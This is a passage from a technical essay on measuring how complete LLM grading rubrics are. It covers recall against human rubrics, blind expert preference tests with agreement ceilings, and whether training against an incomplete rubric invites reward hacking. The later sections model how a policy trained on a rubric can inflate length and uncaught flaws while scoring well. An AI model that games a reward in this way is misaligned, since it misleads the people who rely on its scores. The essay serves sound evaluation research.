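*RubricBench* also tests whether the human criteria help a judge choose the response that people preferred. This is a limited test of completeness, because a rubric can pick the better of two responses without capturing everything that makes it better. The judges used no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human |
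|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Accuracy without a rubric is near or below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers selected difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubric than with their own, and the strongest judges gained nearly as much as the weakest. All seven models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so the gap between the two rubrics may have narrowed since.

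The judges' ability explains little of the gap. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators got 92% right with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini got 83% right with the human rubrics and 54% with its own.

Some of the failures come from a single missing requirement. One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors a response that assumes 3% and calculates a total over one that asks. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with safety prompts. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on about 90% of them with human rubrics but only 25% to 29% with generated rubrics, because the generated rubrics rewarded doing what the user asked and had no criterion for refusing.

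The best evidence on completeness comes from an experiment that shortened the human rubrics at random. With only two human criteria per prompt, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time, and with up to eight it reached 85.3%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. More complete rubrics helped, but with diminishing returns. For Gemini-3-Flash, the first two criteria raised accuracy by 19 points over using no rubric, and the rest together added 10. Two criteria therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit, though they make up well under half of the typical rubric.

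This also means omissions can't explain all of the gap between generated and human rubrics. OpenRubric's method recovers nearly half of the human criteria, or about two per prompt, yet Gemini-3-Flash reached only 58% accuracy with it, far below the 75% it reached with two human criteria alone. The difference must come largely from the ten or so other criteria in each generated rubric, which can outweigh the ones that matter. Higher recall also didn't always bring higher accuracy. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, CheckEval's rubrics had higher recall than OpenRubric's but led to lower accuracy (53.8% against 57.8%).

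Generating more criteria didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers sampled between 4 and 32 rubrics per prompt, accuracy stayed at about 57% with Gemini-3-Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o-mini. Repeatedly asking the model to refine its rubric made almost no difference.

### Would two experts write the same rubric?

Measuring recall means taking the second rubric as the standard, which makes sense only if another expert would have written a similar one. There is little evidence on whether one would. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a check on its benchmark of questions from business school cases.

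Three people experienced in grading such cases worked separately on the same ten questions. Each read the case and the instructor's solution, wrote a rubric of at least three criteria, and used it to grade a model's answer. They saw the automated system's rubric and score only afterward.

On average, their rubrics had 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Suppose one rubric has 9 criteria and another has 12.6. Even if the longer one contained every criterion in the shorter one, the shorter one's recall against it would be only 71%. Some of the difference surely reflects how finely the graders divided the same content. Patel and colleagues don't report how many criteria the rubrics had in common, so the overlap could be much higher or lower.

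The differences seem to have affected the scores. Only 47% of the pairs of human scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other, and for one answer the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Part of this disagreement may come from how strictly each person graded, since everyone applied their own rubric. But all three had the same instructor's solution, which should have made their rubrics more alike, so experts who work from the prompt alone would probably differ more.

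When the graders later compared their rubrics with the automated ones, they judged 96% to be either closely aligned or "divergent but still valid". They also rated every automated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable. An expert can apparently accept a rubric that differs from the one they would have written, so such approval is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

The blind audit in *C2* supports the same conclusion, since it found key constraints missing from only 21% of the original model's rubrics and 10% of the trained model's. Both rates are surprisingly low, because a method that recovers each human criterion 54% of the time, like the best one in *RubricBench*, would miss at least one of five criteria in about 95% of rubrics if its misses were independent.

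The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the models in *C2* saw both responses when they wrote their rubrics, and a "key" constraint is a stricter standard than any criterion in a human rubric. Still, it seems likely that people notice fewer omissions when they read a finished rubric than when they first write down what they would want. The share of rubrics that lack something also varies widely with the method. It is 10% to 21% in this audit, about 41% according to the experts in *RIFT*, and 98% according to the main model judge in Dixit and Hosseini's study of much shorter medical rubrics. Such a figure means little without a description of how the reviewers looked for omissions.

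The audit also found that the trained model's rubrics omitted less than the original model's and were ambiguous much less often (5% against 34%), but more of them set requirements that went beyond the prompt (19% against 13%). Recall doesn't measure this problem, because adding a criterion can't lower recall.

### When both rubrics leave out the same thing

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the second rubric may share the first one's omissions. Recall then overstates completeness, for the same reason that two experts with similar training make capture–recapture estimates too low. Suppose each of two rubrics contains a share $p$ of the criteria that matter, and their choices have a correlation of $r$. The expected recall of one against the other is

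$$p + r(1-p)$$

If each rubric is half complete and the two authors choose their criteria independently, recall is 50%, which matches the true coverage. If their choices have a correlation of 0.4, recall is 70%. If both authors choose exactly the same criteria, recall is 100%, however much they both leave out.

Keeping only the criteria that two experts agree on makes the reference rubric less complete. Suppose one expert lists 10 criteria and another lists 12, with 6 in common. Together they list 16 distinct criteria, and the Lincoln–Petersen formula estimates the total, including criteria neither expert listed, as 10 × 12 / 6, or 20. A reference rubric with only the 6 shared criteria contains less than a third of that total, and those 6 are probably the most obvious ones. If the rubric under test has 5 of the 6 shared criteria and 3 of the other 10, its recall is 83% against the shared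 criteria but 50% against all 16.

*RubricBench* builds its reference rubrics from criteria the experts agreed on. This suits its purpose of finding a prompt's core requirements, but a generated rubric with perfect recall could still be far from complete. To measure completeness this way, researchers should keep each expert's original draft, remove only the criteria that are wrong or irrelevant, and calculate recall against the rest. The original drafts can also be used to estimate how many criteria both experts missed, with the same caveats as estimates of missed flaws.

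Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, yet most of the wrong doses and thresholds planted in Farrow's experiment had no relevant question-specific criterion. A second group of physicians writing rubrics from the same prompts would probably list the main advice and warning signs again, and leave out most of the same numbers. Recall between the two sets could be high even if neither had a criterion that would catch a tenfold overdose. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would fit with how little Rubricon gained from checking its rubrics against the prompt's explicit requirements.

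Giving the second group different information should reduce the overlap in what the experts miss. One expert could write criteria from the prompt alone, another could start from a list of common errors such as wrong doses and missed contraindications, and a third could first read a few poor answers. A pediatrician given only the parent's question may not think to forbid aspirin, but would almost certainly do so if asked which medicines are dangerous for a four-year-old.

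## Checking rubric scores against blind expert preferences

The tests so far all depend on someone naming flaws or criteria. A simpler test is to check whether the answer experts prefer gets the higher rubric score. The experts choose between two answers without seeing the rubric, so their choice can reflect qualities that nobody thought to write down.

### The design

1. Draw pairs of responses to the same prompts from the models that the rubric will grade.
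2. Remove the models' names and show each pair in random order to at least two experts who did not write the rubric and cannot see it or the scores.
3. Have each expert, working alone, choose the better response or call a tie, and write down why.
4. Have a grader score each response separately with the rubric.
5. Count how often the response with the higher score is the one the expert preferred.

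A comparison can't show what a rubric lacks if the judge sees the rubric. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses a model to compare each system's work with an expert's. The model isn't told who did the work, but it is given the rubric, so its verdicts aren't an independent check on the criteria.

Removing a model's name from a response is not always enough to hide which model wrote it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabeled work on 220 tasks from their own occupations. The researchers acknowledge that style may have revealed some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

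#### Ties and margins

Suppose experts prefer the higher-scoring response in 60 of 100 pairs and the lower-scoring one in 20, and the scores tie in the remaining 20. Agreement is 75% if ties are excluded and 70% if each tie counts as half an agreement. The second figure is the paired AUROC from the planted-error test, with the expert's choice in place of the planted error. Pairs where the experts have a clear preference but the scores tie are a good place to look for a missing criterion.

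*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) let experts answer "tie" or "both bad", so they didn't have to choose between two useless answers. Pairs marked either way can't show which response deserves the higher score, so they don't belong in the main figure. But if the rubric scores in such a pair are far apart, the rubric may be rewarding something that experts don't value.

Agreement between rubric scores and expert preferences should rise with the size of the score difference. A difference of 0.02 could come from one grading mistake, while a difference of 0.3 usually involves several criteria or one with a very large weight. Pairs are worth reading closely when the score favors, by a wide margin, the response the experts did not prefer.

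#### Why close pairs are more informative

Suppose half the pairs match a strong model with a weak one, and the rubric ranks all of these correctly. In the other half, the responses are close in quality, and the rubric does no better than chance. It still ranks 75% of all pairs correctly, although it can't distinguish between good answers. Weak answers often fail in many ways at once, so almost any sensible criterion separates them from strong ones.

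Patwardhan's group found that experts agreed most with each other and with an automated grader when judging the least capable models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's.

Close pairs also resemble the comparisons that matter in training, where GRPO compares several responses by the same policy to the same prompt. But experts disagree about close pairs more often, so a study needs more experts per pair and a correction for the experts' mistakes.

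### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Suppose every pair has a truly better response, and each expert picks it with probability $a$, independently of the other expert. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$h = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

If the experts agree on 82% of pairs, then $a = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$, so each expert matches the underlying preference 90% of the time.

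Now suppose the rubric ranks a share $q$ of the pairs correctly. It agrees with one expert at the rate

$$r = qa + (1-q)(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac12 + \frac{r-\tfrac12}{2a-1}$$

A rubric that agrees with one expert on 74% of pairs therefore ranks 80% of them correctly (0.5 + 0.24/0.8). A perfect rubric would agree with that expert 90% of the time. This ceiling is higher than the 82% agreement between experts because a second expert, unlike a perfect rubric, also makes mistakes.

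With 200 independent pairs, the 95% interval around 74% is about 68% to 80%. This puts $q$ between 72% and 88%, even if the 82% is exact. If several pairs share a prompt, the interval should again come from resampling prompts.

#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes there are no ties and the experts' mistakes are independent. If two experts favor a worse answer because it looks tidier, they agree more often and seem more accurate than they are. The "underlying preference" is then what experts tend to choose, which may not be the better response. The calculation also assumes the rubric's mistakes are independent of the experts'. If the rubric and the experts both favor longer answers, their agreement overstates how well the rubric ranks quality.

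The least plausible assumption is that experts make mistakes at the same rate on every pair. The opposite extreme is that they are always right on some pairs and guess on the rest. For two experts to agree on 82% of pairs, they would have to guess on 36% and match on half of those by chance. No rubric can predict a guess, so even a perfect one would agree with an expert on only 82% of pairs. The highest agreement a rubric could reach is therefore somewhere between 82% and 90%. In the guessing case, a rubric with 74% agreement would match the expert by luck on 18 of every 100 pairs. The other 56 matches would come from the 64 pairs where experts don't guess, so the rubric would rank 87.5% of those correctly.

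The best evidence that difficulty varies comes from judgments about single criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline responses and seldom over clearly good or bad ones. The measure of quality came from the same verdicts, which automatically produces some of this pattern, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers left out the case in question. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so systematic differences in leniency were small.

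Agreement on preferences can be much lower than 82%. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had three physicians label each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. The table applies the two extreme assumptions to three studies:

| Study | Agreement between experts | Ceiling if experts guess on some pairs | Ceiling with one error rate |
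|---|---|---|---|
| Yifei and colleagues | 84% | 84% | 91% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | 71% | 82% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 70% | 70% | 82% |

These ceilings are rough. The formulas leave out ties, which Yifei's group allowed and Patwardhan's group counted as half a match with a preference.

Using several experts per pair can raise the highest agreement a rubric could reach with expert preferences. If each of three experts is right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't improve accuracy on pairs where all three are guessing.

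### ResearchQA's expert study

ResearchQA contains about 21,000 research questions drawn from survey articles, with rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini. To test the rubrics, Yifei and colleagues recruited 31 annotators from eight fields. Nearly all were PhD students, and about half were in natural language processing. The annotators compared pairs of answers from two systems that look up papers before responding, and the most common choice became the label for each pair.

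Annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly which answer was better, matched the label for about 71% of pairs. With a rubric added, it matched about 74%, closing roughly a quarter of the gap to human agreement.

The 74% accuracy comes from adding the model's direct preference to the rubric score, so it doesn't measure the rubric alone. The model judges each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and an answer gets 4 points each time the model chooses it. The answer also gets 0 to 4 points for each rubric item, depending on how fully it covers the item. When the model chooses the same answer both times, the other answer wins only if its rubric score is more than 8 points higher, out of a maximum of 32 for an eight-item rubric. The three-percentage-point gain in accuracy therefore shows how much the rubric adds to the model's direct preference.

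Yifei and colleagues treat 84% as an upper bound, but by the argument above, that is correct only if the annotators guessed on every pair they could get wrong. If every annotator instead had the same error rate on every pair, a perfect judge would match a single annotator 91% of the time, and the judge with 74% agreement would rank about 79% of pairs correctly. The judge's true accuracy is probably closer to 74%, because a label chosen by several annotators is more accurate than one annotator's choice.

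The annotators also rated how well each answer covered each rubric item. If they read the items before choosing an answer, the criteria may have influenced their choices and inflated the agreement.

#### The effect of rubric size

The study also varied the number of rubric items. All three judge models agreed with the experts more often when the researchers added rubrics. Agreement generally improved most with rubrics that combined items based on a survey article with items written from the question alone.

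Scoring the same pairs with random subsets of the criteria adds little work to any preference study. If agreement with the experts is still rising when the last criteria are added, the rubric is probably too short. If agreement has leveled off, more criteria of the same kind are unlikely to help, but a different kind still might. For example, adding twenty more criteria about warning signs and plain language to the ear-infection rubric would not help it detect the aspirin problem.

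### Tests of expert-written rubrics

There is much less evidence on expert-written rubrics. *RubricBench* checked human-written rubrics against preferences, but took those preferences from existing benchmarks. No published study seems to have tested the expert-written rubrics from GDPval, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional or ProfBench against the choices of other experts who had not seen the rubrics.

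*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) came close to checking rubric scores against blind expert preferences. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for AI-generated medical notes, two working separately on each of 823 cases. Before writing a rubric, each clinician read three to five notes without knowing which company's model wrote them, and picked the best and the worst. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three grading runs was above the worst note's highest.

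Among the 1,646 rubrics in the final set, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 points out of 100. This is little evidence of how well expert rubrics work in general, because rubrics that failed to rank the two notes correctly were excluded. The acceptance rate is more informative. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and only 3,060 passed, even though the test compared the best note with the worst and the clinician writing the rubric had already chosen both. Some of the rubrics that failed may have been early drafts, or their two notes may have been nearly the same.

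Shah's data would allow a better test of whether one clinician's rubric predicts the other clinician's picks. The paper instead compares how the two rubrics rank ten notes for the same case. In the first four versions of the system, the median rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.47 and 0.57, so the rubrics ordered about 74% to 79% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. In the last three versions, the notes were better, with median scores near 95% instead of 84%, and agreement fell to about 69% to 72%. As with planted errors, a test on a weak model's responses may be too favorable.

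The other benchmarks each have only part of the necessary data. For GDPval, Patwardhan's group collected nine expert comparisons of each model's output with a professional's work on each task, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Expert-written rubrics also exist for GDPval tasks, but the paper doesn't test any rubric against the experts' preferences. HealthBench's tens of thousands of physician verdicts cover whether a response meets a single criterion, not which response is better.

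*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains experts' verdicts on 7,347 combinations of a response and a criterion, covering 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. On a sample of 1,127 combinations, annotators agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.912). This shows that experts can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't test whether the criteria cover everything that makes a response good. Each task has three responses, so if a second group of experts ranked them blind, the rankings would provide 240 pairs for checking the rubric scores.

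Lyu's group has both preferences and rubrics, but the rubrics can't serve as an independent test. GPT-5.1 drafted them after seeing which answer the physicians preferred, and physicians then revised them.

### Why agreement is not completeness

An incomplete rubric can rank responses well if responses with the qualities it lists also tend to have the ones it omits. In the ear-infection example, a model that includes the warning signs may also be less likely to suggest aspirin. The five-line rubric would then usually give the safer answer a higher score, even though it has no criterion on aspirin.

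A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose listed and unlisted qualities matter equally, and the differences between two responses follow a bell curve. If the correlation between the listed and unlisted differences is $\rho$, a rubric that measures the listed half perfectly and ignores the other half ranks this share of pairs correctly:

$$q = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

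| Correlation between listed and unlisted qualities | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 90% |

The rubric captures half of quality in every row. It needs a correlation of only about 0.3 to reach the 80% from the earlier example. The correlation also depends on the sample, so a rubric that ranks one model's responses well may do worse on another's.

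Similarly, two very different rubrics can agree. As Shah and colleagues note, two rubrics can produce identical rankings while emphasizing different aspects of care.

Preferences also count a catastrophic failure the same as a minor defect. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost in GDPval, they called about 3% of the losses catastrophic and most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A rubric that misranked only the catastrophic cases would still agree with the experts on about 97% of those pairs.

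Conversely, a rubric with no missing criteria can still rank responses badly. Under the ear-infection rubric with an aspirin penalty of only 1 point, the dangerous answer scores 0.95, while a safe answer that uses medical jargon scores 0.9. Experts would prefer the safe answer. Grading mistakes can also cause bad rankings.

### Finding the cause of each disagreement

To learn about completeness from preferences, researchers have to separate missing criteria from the other causes of disagreement. Suppose the rubric with 74% agreement disagrees with one expert on 52 of 200 pairs. If the one-rate assumptions hold, the expert is wrong in 16 of these (0.8 × 0.1 × 200) and the rubric is wrong in 36 (0.2 × 0.9 × 200). In another 4 pairs, both are wrong, so they agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake.

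A few more blind opinions on each pair where the expert and the rubric disagreed should correct many of the expert's mistakes. In the GDPval review, 23% of the second opinions on GPT-5's losses favored GPT-5. The new experts should also see some pairs on which the first expert and the rubric agreed, because rechecking only the disputed pairs can raise agreement but never lower it.

Experts should write down their reasons when they choose a response, before anyone knows the rubric scores. A matcher can then apply the repair test to each stated problem. Patwardhan et al. clustered experts' explanations and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Stated reasons are only a guide, since people don't always know why they prefer something.

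**A better grader**, either a person or a stronger model, can regrade the responses. Changing the grader can move scores considerably. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded one model on HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B instead of the usual GPT-4.1 and got a score 6.9 points above OpenAI's figure, or 11.6 on the hard subset. Yet the new grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. If a lenient grader raises both scores in a pair equally, their order stays the same, so regrading may correct the order of fewer pairs than these shifts suggest.

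**Refit the weights.** Weights are often a matter of judgment, and *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having people set them without a transparent rationale. To see whether different weights would help, researchers can group criteria into a few categories, such as safety, accuracy and style, and fit the preferences with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k \beta_k (S_{k,A}-S_{k,B})}}$$

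Here $S_{k,A}$ is response A's score on category $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the fitted weight of that category. Fitting a weight for every criterion is rarely possible, because most criteria apply to only one prompt. The new weights need testing on prompts left out of the fit, because they can partly reflect noise.

If the response the expert prefers in a pair doesn't score higher than the other on any criterion, no reweighting can put it ahead. The disagreement must then come from a missing criterion, a grading mistake or the expert's judgment.

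In the example, the count might go like this:

| Step | Disagreements left |
|---|---|
| First comparison with one expert | 52 |
| After more experts settle the first expert's mistakes | 36 |
| After a better grader rescores the responses | 26 |
| After refitting the weights | 18 |

Each step can also create disagreements on pairs where the rubric and the experts used to agree, so these are net figures. Regrading should come before refitting the weights, because otherwise the new weights will compensate for the old grader's mistakes.

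The remaining 18 pairs, or 9% of the total, are the most likely to reveal missing criteria. If the experts' reasons point to the same unlisted problem in several of them, that is strong evidence that the rubric needs a criterion for it, and adding one should correct the ranking of those pairs. But the 9% doesn't measure the share of flaws the rubric misses. A missing criterion affects a pair's ranking only when including it would change which response scores higher, so a rubric can miss many flaws and still misrank few pairs.

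### When experts are swayed by length and polish

Experts can also prefer the wrong response. A long, well-formatted answer can seem more thorough than it is, and a rubric that rightly gives no credit for formatting will then appear incomplete. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of automatically written survey articles, suggests that experts comparing the content of two surveys responded partly to section titles and headings.

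Presentation seems to have mattered in GDPval too. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share of wins and ties and was particularly strong in layout and appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting and other errors, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

The experts may have been right to prefer the tidier files, since a professional would have to fix a slide with text running off the edge. If experts keep choosing the tidier file for this reason, the rubric probably lacks a criterion on layout. Only 3% of the criteria in *ProfBench* concern style. That may be enough for written reports, but a similar rubric for slides and spreadsheets could miss the main reason GPT-5 lost.

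Length is harder to deal with because it can affect both rubric scores and expert preferences. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word guideline, one research system's answers grew from 267 words to 1,431 on average, and its rubric score rose from 76% to 85%. If experts also prefer longer answers, they will agree with the rubric more often for a reason unrelated to completeness. The effect on scores is not always large. In *ProfBench*, a setting that made GPT-5's answers about a third longer raised its score by only 1.1 points.

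Researchers can reduce these problems by pairing responses of similar length, showing text answers in the same plain format, and asking experts to judge substance before making their overall choice. They can also add the difference in length to the regression and check whether it predicts preferences after controlling for the criteria scores.

Ordinary users' preferences are a poor substitute for a medical rubric's intended standard. In Lyu's study, physicians matched the original labels from ordinary users only 60% to 64% of the time. Even physicians can miss the same errors as the rubric, such as invented citations and wrong thresholds. Experts with time to check facts should catch more of these errors, but each comparison will cost more.

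## What a coverage rate can and cannot say about training against the rubric

A rubric that catches 80% or 95% of a model's flaws sounds fairly safe to train against. The argument for that conclusion runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts list the flaws in a sample of responses, and the rubric's criteria catch most of them.
2. The responses the model writes during training will resemble the sample.
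3. Training removes the flaws that cost points and leaves the other flaws as they were.
4. The uncaught flaws are no more serious than the caught ones.
5. Training therefore fixes most of what is wrong with the responses and leaves little room for reward hacking.

A coverage rate is evidence only for the first line. The three premises after it need their own evidence, and each can be false even if the coverage rate is exactly right.

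### Ten flaws, eight of them caught

Suppose a base model's response has 10 flaws and the rubric catches 8 of them. Training then cuts the caught flaws to 2. The result depends on what happens to the others:

| | Caught | Uncaught | Total | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| After, if uncaught flaws stay at 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| After, if uncaught flaws rise to 11 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 15% |

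A response with 4 flaws after training is much better than before, even though coverage has fallen to 50%, while one with 13 flaws is worse than before. The rubric score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the flaws the rubric catches.

Longer answers are likely to earn more credit when most criteria reward content and few penalize faults, so training against the rubric could make answers longer. An answer 5.5 times as long, with the same rate of uncaught flaws per word, would have 11 uncaught flaws. That much growth is possible, since answers lengthened almost as much in Yifei's test without a word guideline, though that test involved no training.

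If all flaws are equally severe, harm begins when uncaught flaws grow by more than caught flaws shrink. Here the caught flaws fell by 6, so the response gets worse once the uncaught ones pass 8. More generally, let $C$ be the coverage rate before training, $r$ the share of caught flaws that training removes, and $g$ the factor by which uncaught flaws multiply. The response ends up worse if

$$g > 1 + \frac{rC}{1-C}$$

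When training removes three-quarters of the caught flaws, the break-even factor is 4 at 80% coverage and about 15 at 95%. The factor is so large at 95% partly because there are few uncaught flaws to multiply. The response can gain 6 uncaught flaws at 80% coverage and 7.1 at 95% before it is worse off. If the new flaws come with added text and have little to do with the old ones, the extra 15 points of coverage leave room for about one more flaw.

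*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same starting point to define reward hacking. A policy optimized for a proxy reward is hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. By that definition, only the response with 13 flaws counts as hacking. The definition covers proxies that correlate with true reward under the base policy, so a rubric can agree well with experts before training and still lead to hacking.

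### Whether the sample resembles what training produces

The gaps a sample reveals in a rubric depend on which models wrote the responses. *RubricCraft* repaired 259 spreadsheet rubrics twice, first using attempts by a single model and then using attempts by three. The single model's attempts led to changes in 30 rubrics and the three models' attempts to changes in 29, but only 9 rubrics were changed both times. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the 20 repairs that only the three models' attempts had prompted. They judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 regressions, so most of the extra changes seem to have been worthwhile. Because training gradually changes the model, a rubric that looks complete when checked against the base model's responses may have gaps when applied to the trained model's.

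The direction of the change is predictable. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the ideal solution is then

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $S$ is the rubric score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and a smaller $\beta$ means more optimization pressure. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of a response that scores 0.9, relative to one that scores 0.6, by about 20.

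High-scoring responses have few flaws that the rubric catches, almost by definition. Suppose 90 of 100 sampled responses each have 8 caught flaws and 2 uncaught, while the other 10 score 0.3 higher and each have 1 caught and 4 uncaught. The coverage rate is 77%. If each of the 10 counts 20 times, as it would after training, the rate falls to 48% because the mix of responses has changed, even though no new kind of flaw has appeared.

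#### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out what this reweighting does to quality. They assume that the score is a function $f$ of true quality, that the base model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in true quality, and that the scores have the same even spread. The chance that a trained response beats a base response is then

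$$W = \int_0^1 q(u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response that scores $u$, and $p(u)$ describes how common that score is after training. The exponential gives the top scores nearly all the weight. How far the policy moves from the base model doesn't depend on $f$, so the formula compares good and bad scoring rules at equal distances.

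The table applies the formula to scores that put half the responses in exactly the wrong order:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses in the right order | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| Worse half reversed | 57% | 90% | 99% |
| Better half reversed | 56% | 60% | 51% |

Under light pressure, the three give nearly the same results. Under heavy pressure, reversing the better half removes almost all the benefit of training, while reversing the worse half removes almost none. A coverage rate counts a flaw the same wherever it occurs, and most flaws occur in the worse responses. Two rubrics with the same rate can therefore give very different results in training.

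An incomplete rubric doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that responses with the same score have the same quality. Under such a rubric, the answer that recommends aspirin and a flawless answer both score 1. The formula still works if $q(u)$ is the *average* true quality of responses that score $u$. The important question for a rubric is then how good the top-scoring responses are. One way to find out is to sample many responses per prompt and have experts read only the highest-scoring ones.

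Zhang and colleagues also measured how often rubric scores matched a judge model's preference between two responses. Rubrics written from the prompt alone matched it 66.2% of the time for pairs from a weak model, but only 40.3% for pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. After GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing four pairs of excellent responses, agreement rose by 8.9 points on the strong pairs and 2.7 on the weak ones. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so these figures measure agreement with one model's preferences.

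### Whether unlisted flaws stay put

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that an incomplete objective is harmless if it values the listed attributes correctly and the agent cannot change the omitted ones. Every gain in the score is then a real gain. Most of the paper is about agents that can change the omitted attributes.

In the model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is always better. A shared limit on resources forces trade-offs between them. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes. If optimization converges, each omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of it and spend the freed resources on an included one.

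The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. This is worse than if it had started with 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, but better than if it had started with a total of 10.

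A second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually does harm, whatever the starting point. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Fully optimizing the objective can then drive utility below any given level.

For rubrics, the crucial assumption is that listed and unlisted qualities compete for a limited resource. Under a word limit they often do, since a longer list of warning signs leaves less room for the dose. But "ibuprofen" takes no more space than "aspirin", so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to recommend aspirin more often. Practice on listed qualities might even make a model more careful in general. Training also stops well short of complete optimization. The theorems are best read as a warning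 about the direction of change where qualities compete, and they don't predict its size.

Without a word limit, a response has more room for both the qualities the rubric lists and those it doesn't, but each added sentence can introduce an error. The 11 uncaught flaws in the example arise this way, without any trade-off between the two kinds of quality.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion by adapting Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In their version, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. Its objective gives some weight to true quality and some to the evaluation. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into qualities the evaluation doesn't cover.

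Suppose two qualities matter equally, only one is on the rubric, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If an agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to true quality, it spends 80% of its effort on the listed quality. Total quality is then about 5% below the maximum, which comes from an even split of effort.

"Too little" here means less than the ideal, not less than before training. If training also increased total effort by half, total quality would rise from 1.41 to 1.64, even though unlisted quality would fall from 0.71 to 0.55. So the result supports the claim that training on an incomplete rubric is inefficient, but not that it makes responses worse than the base model's.

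### Whether uncaught flaws are as serious as caught ones

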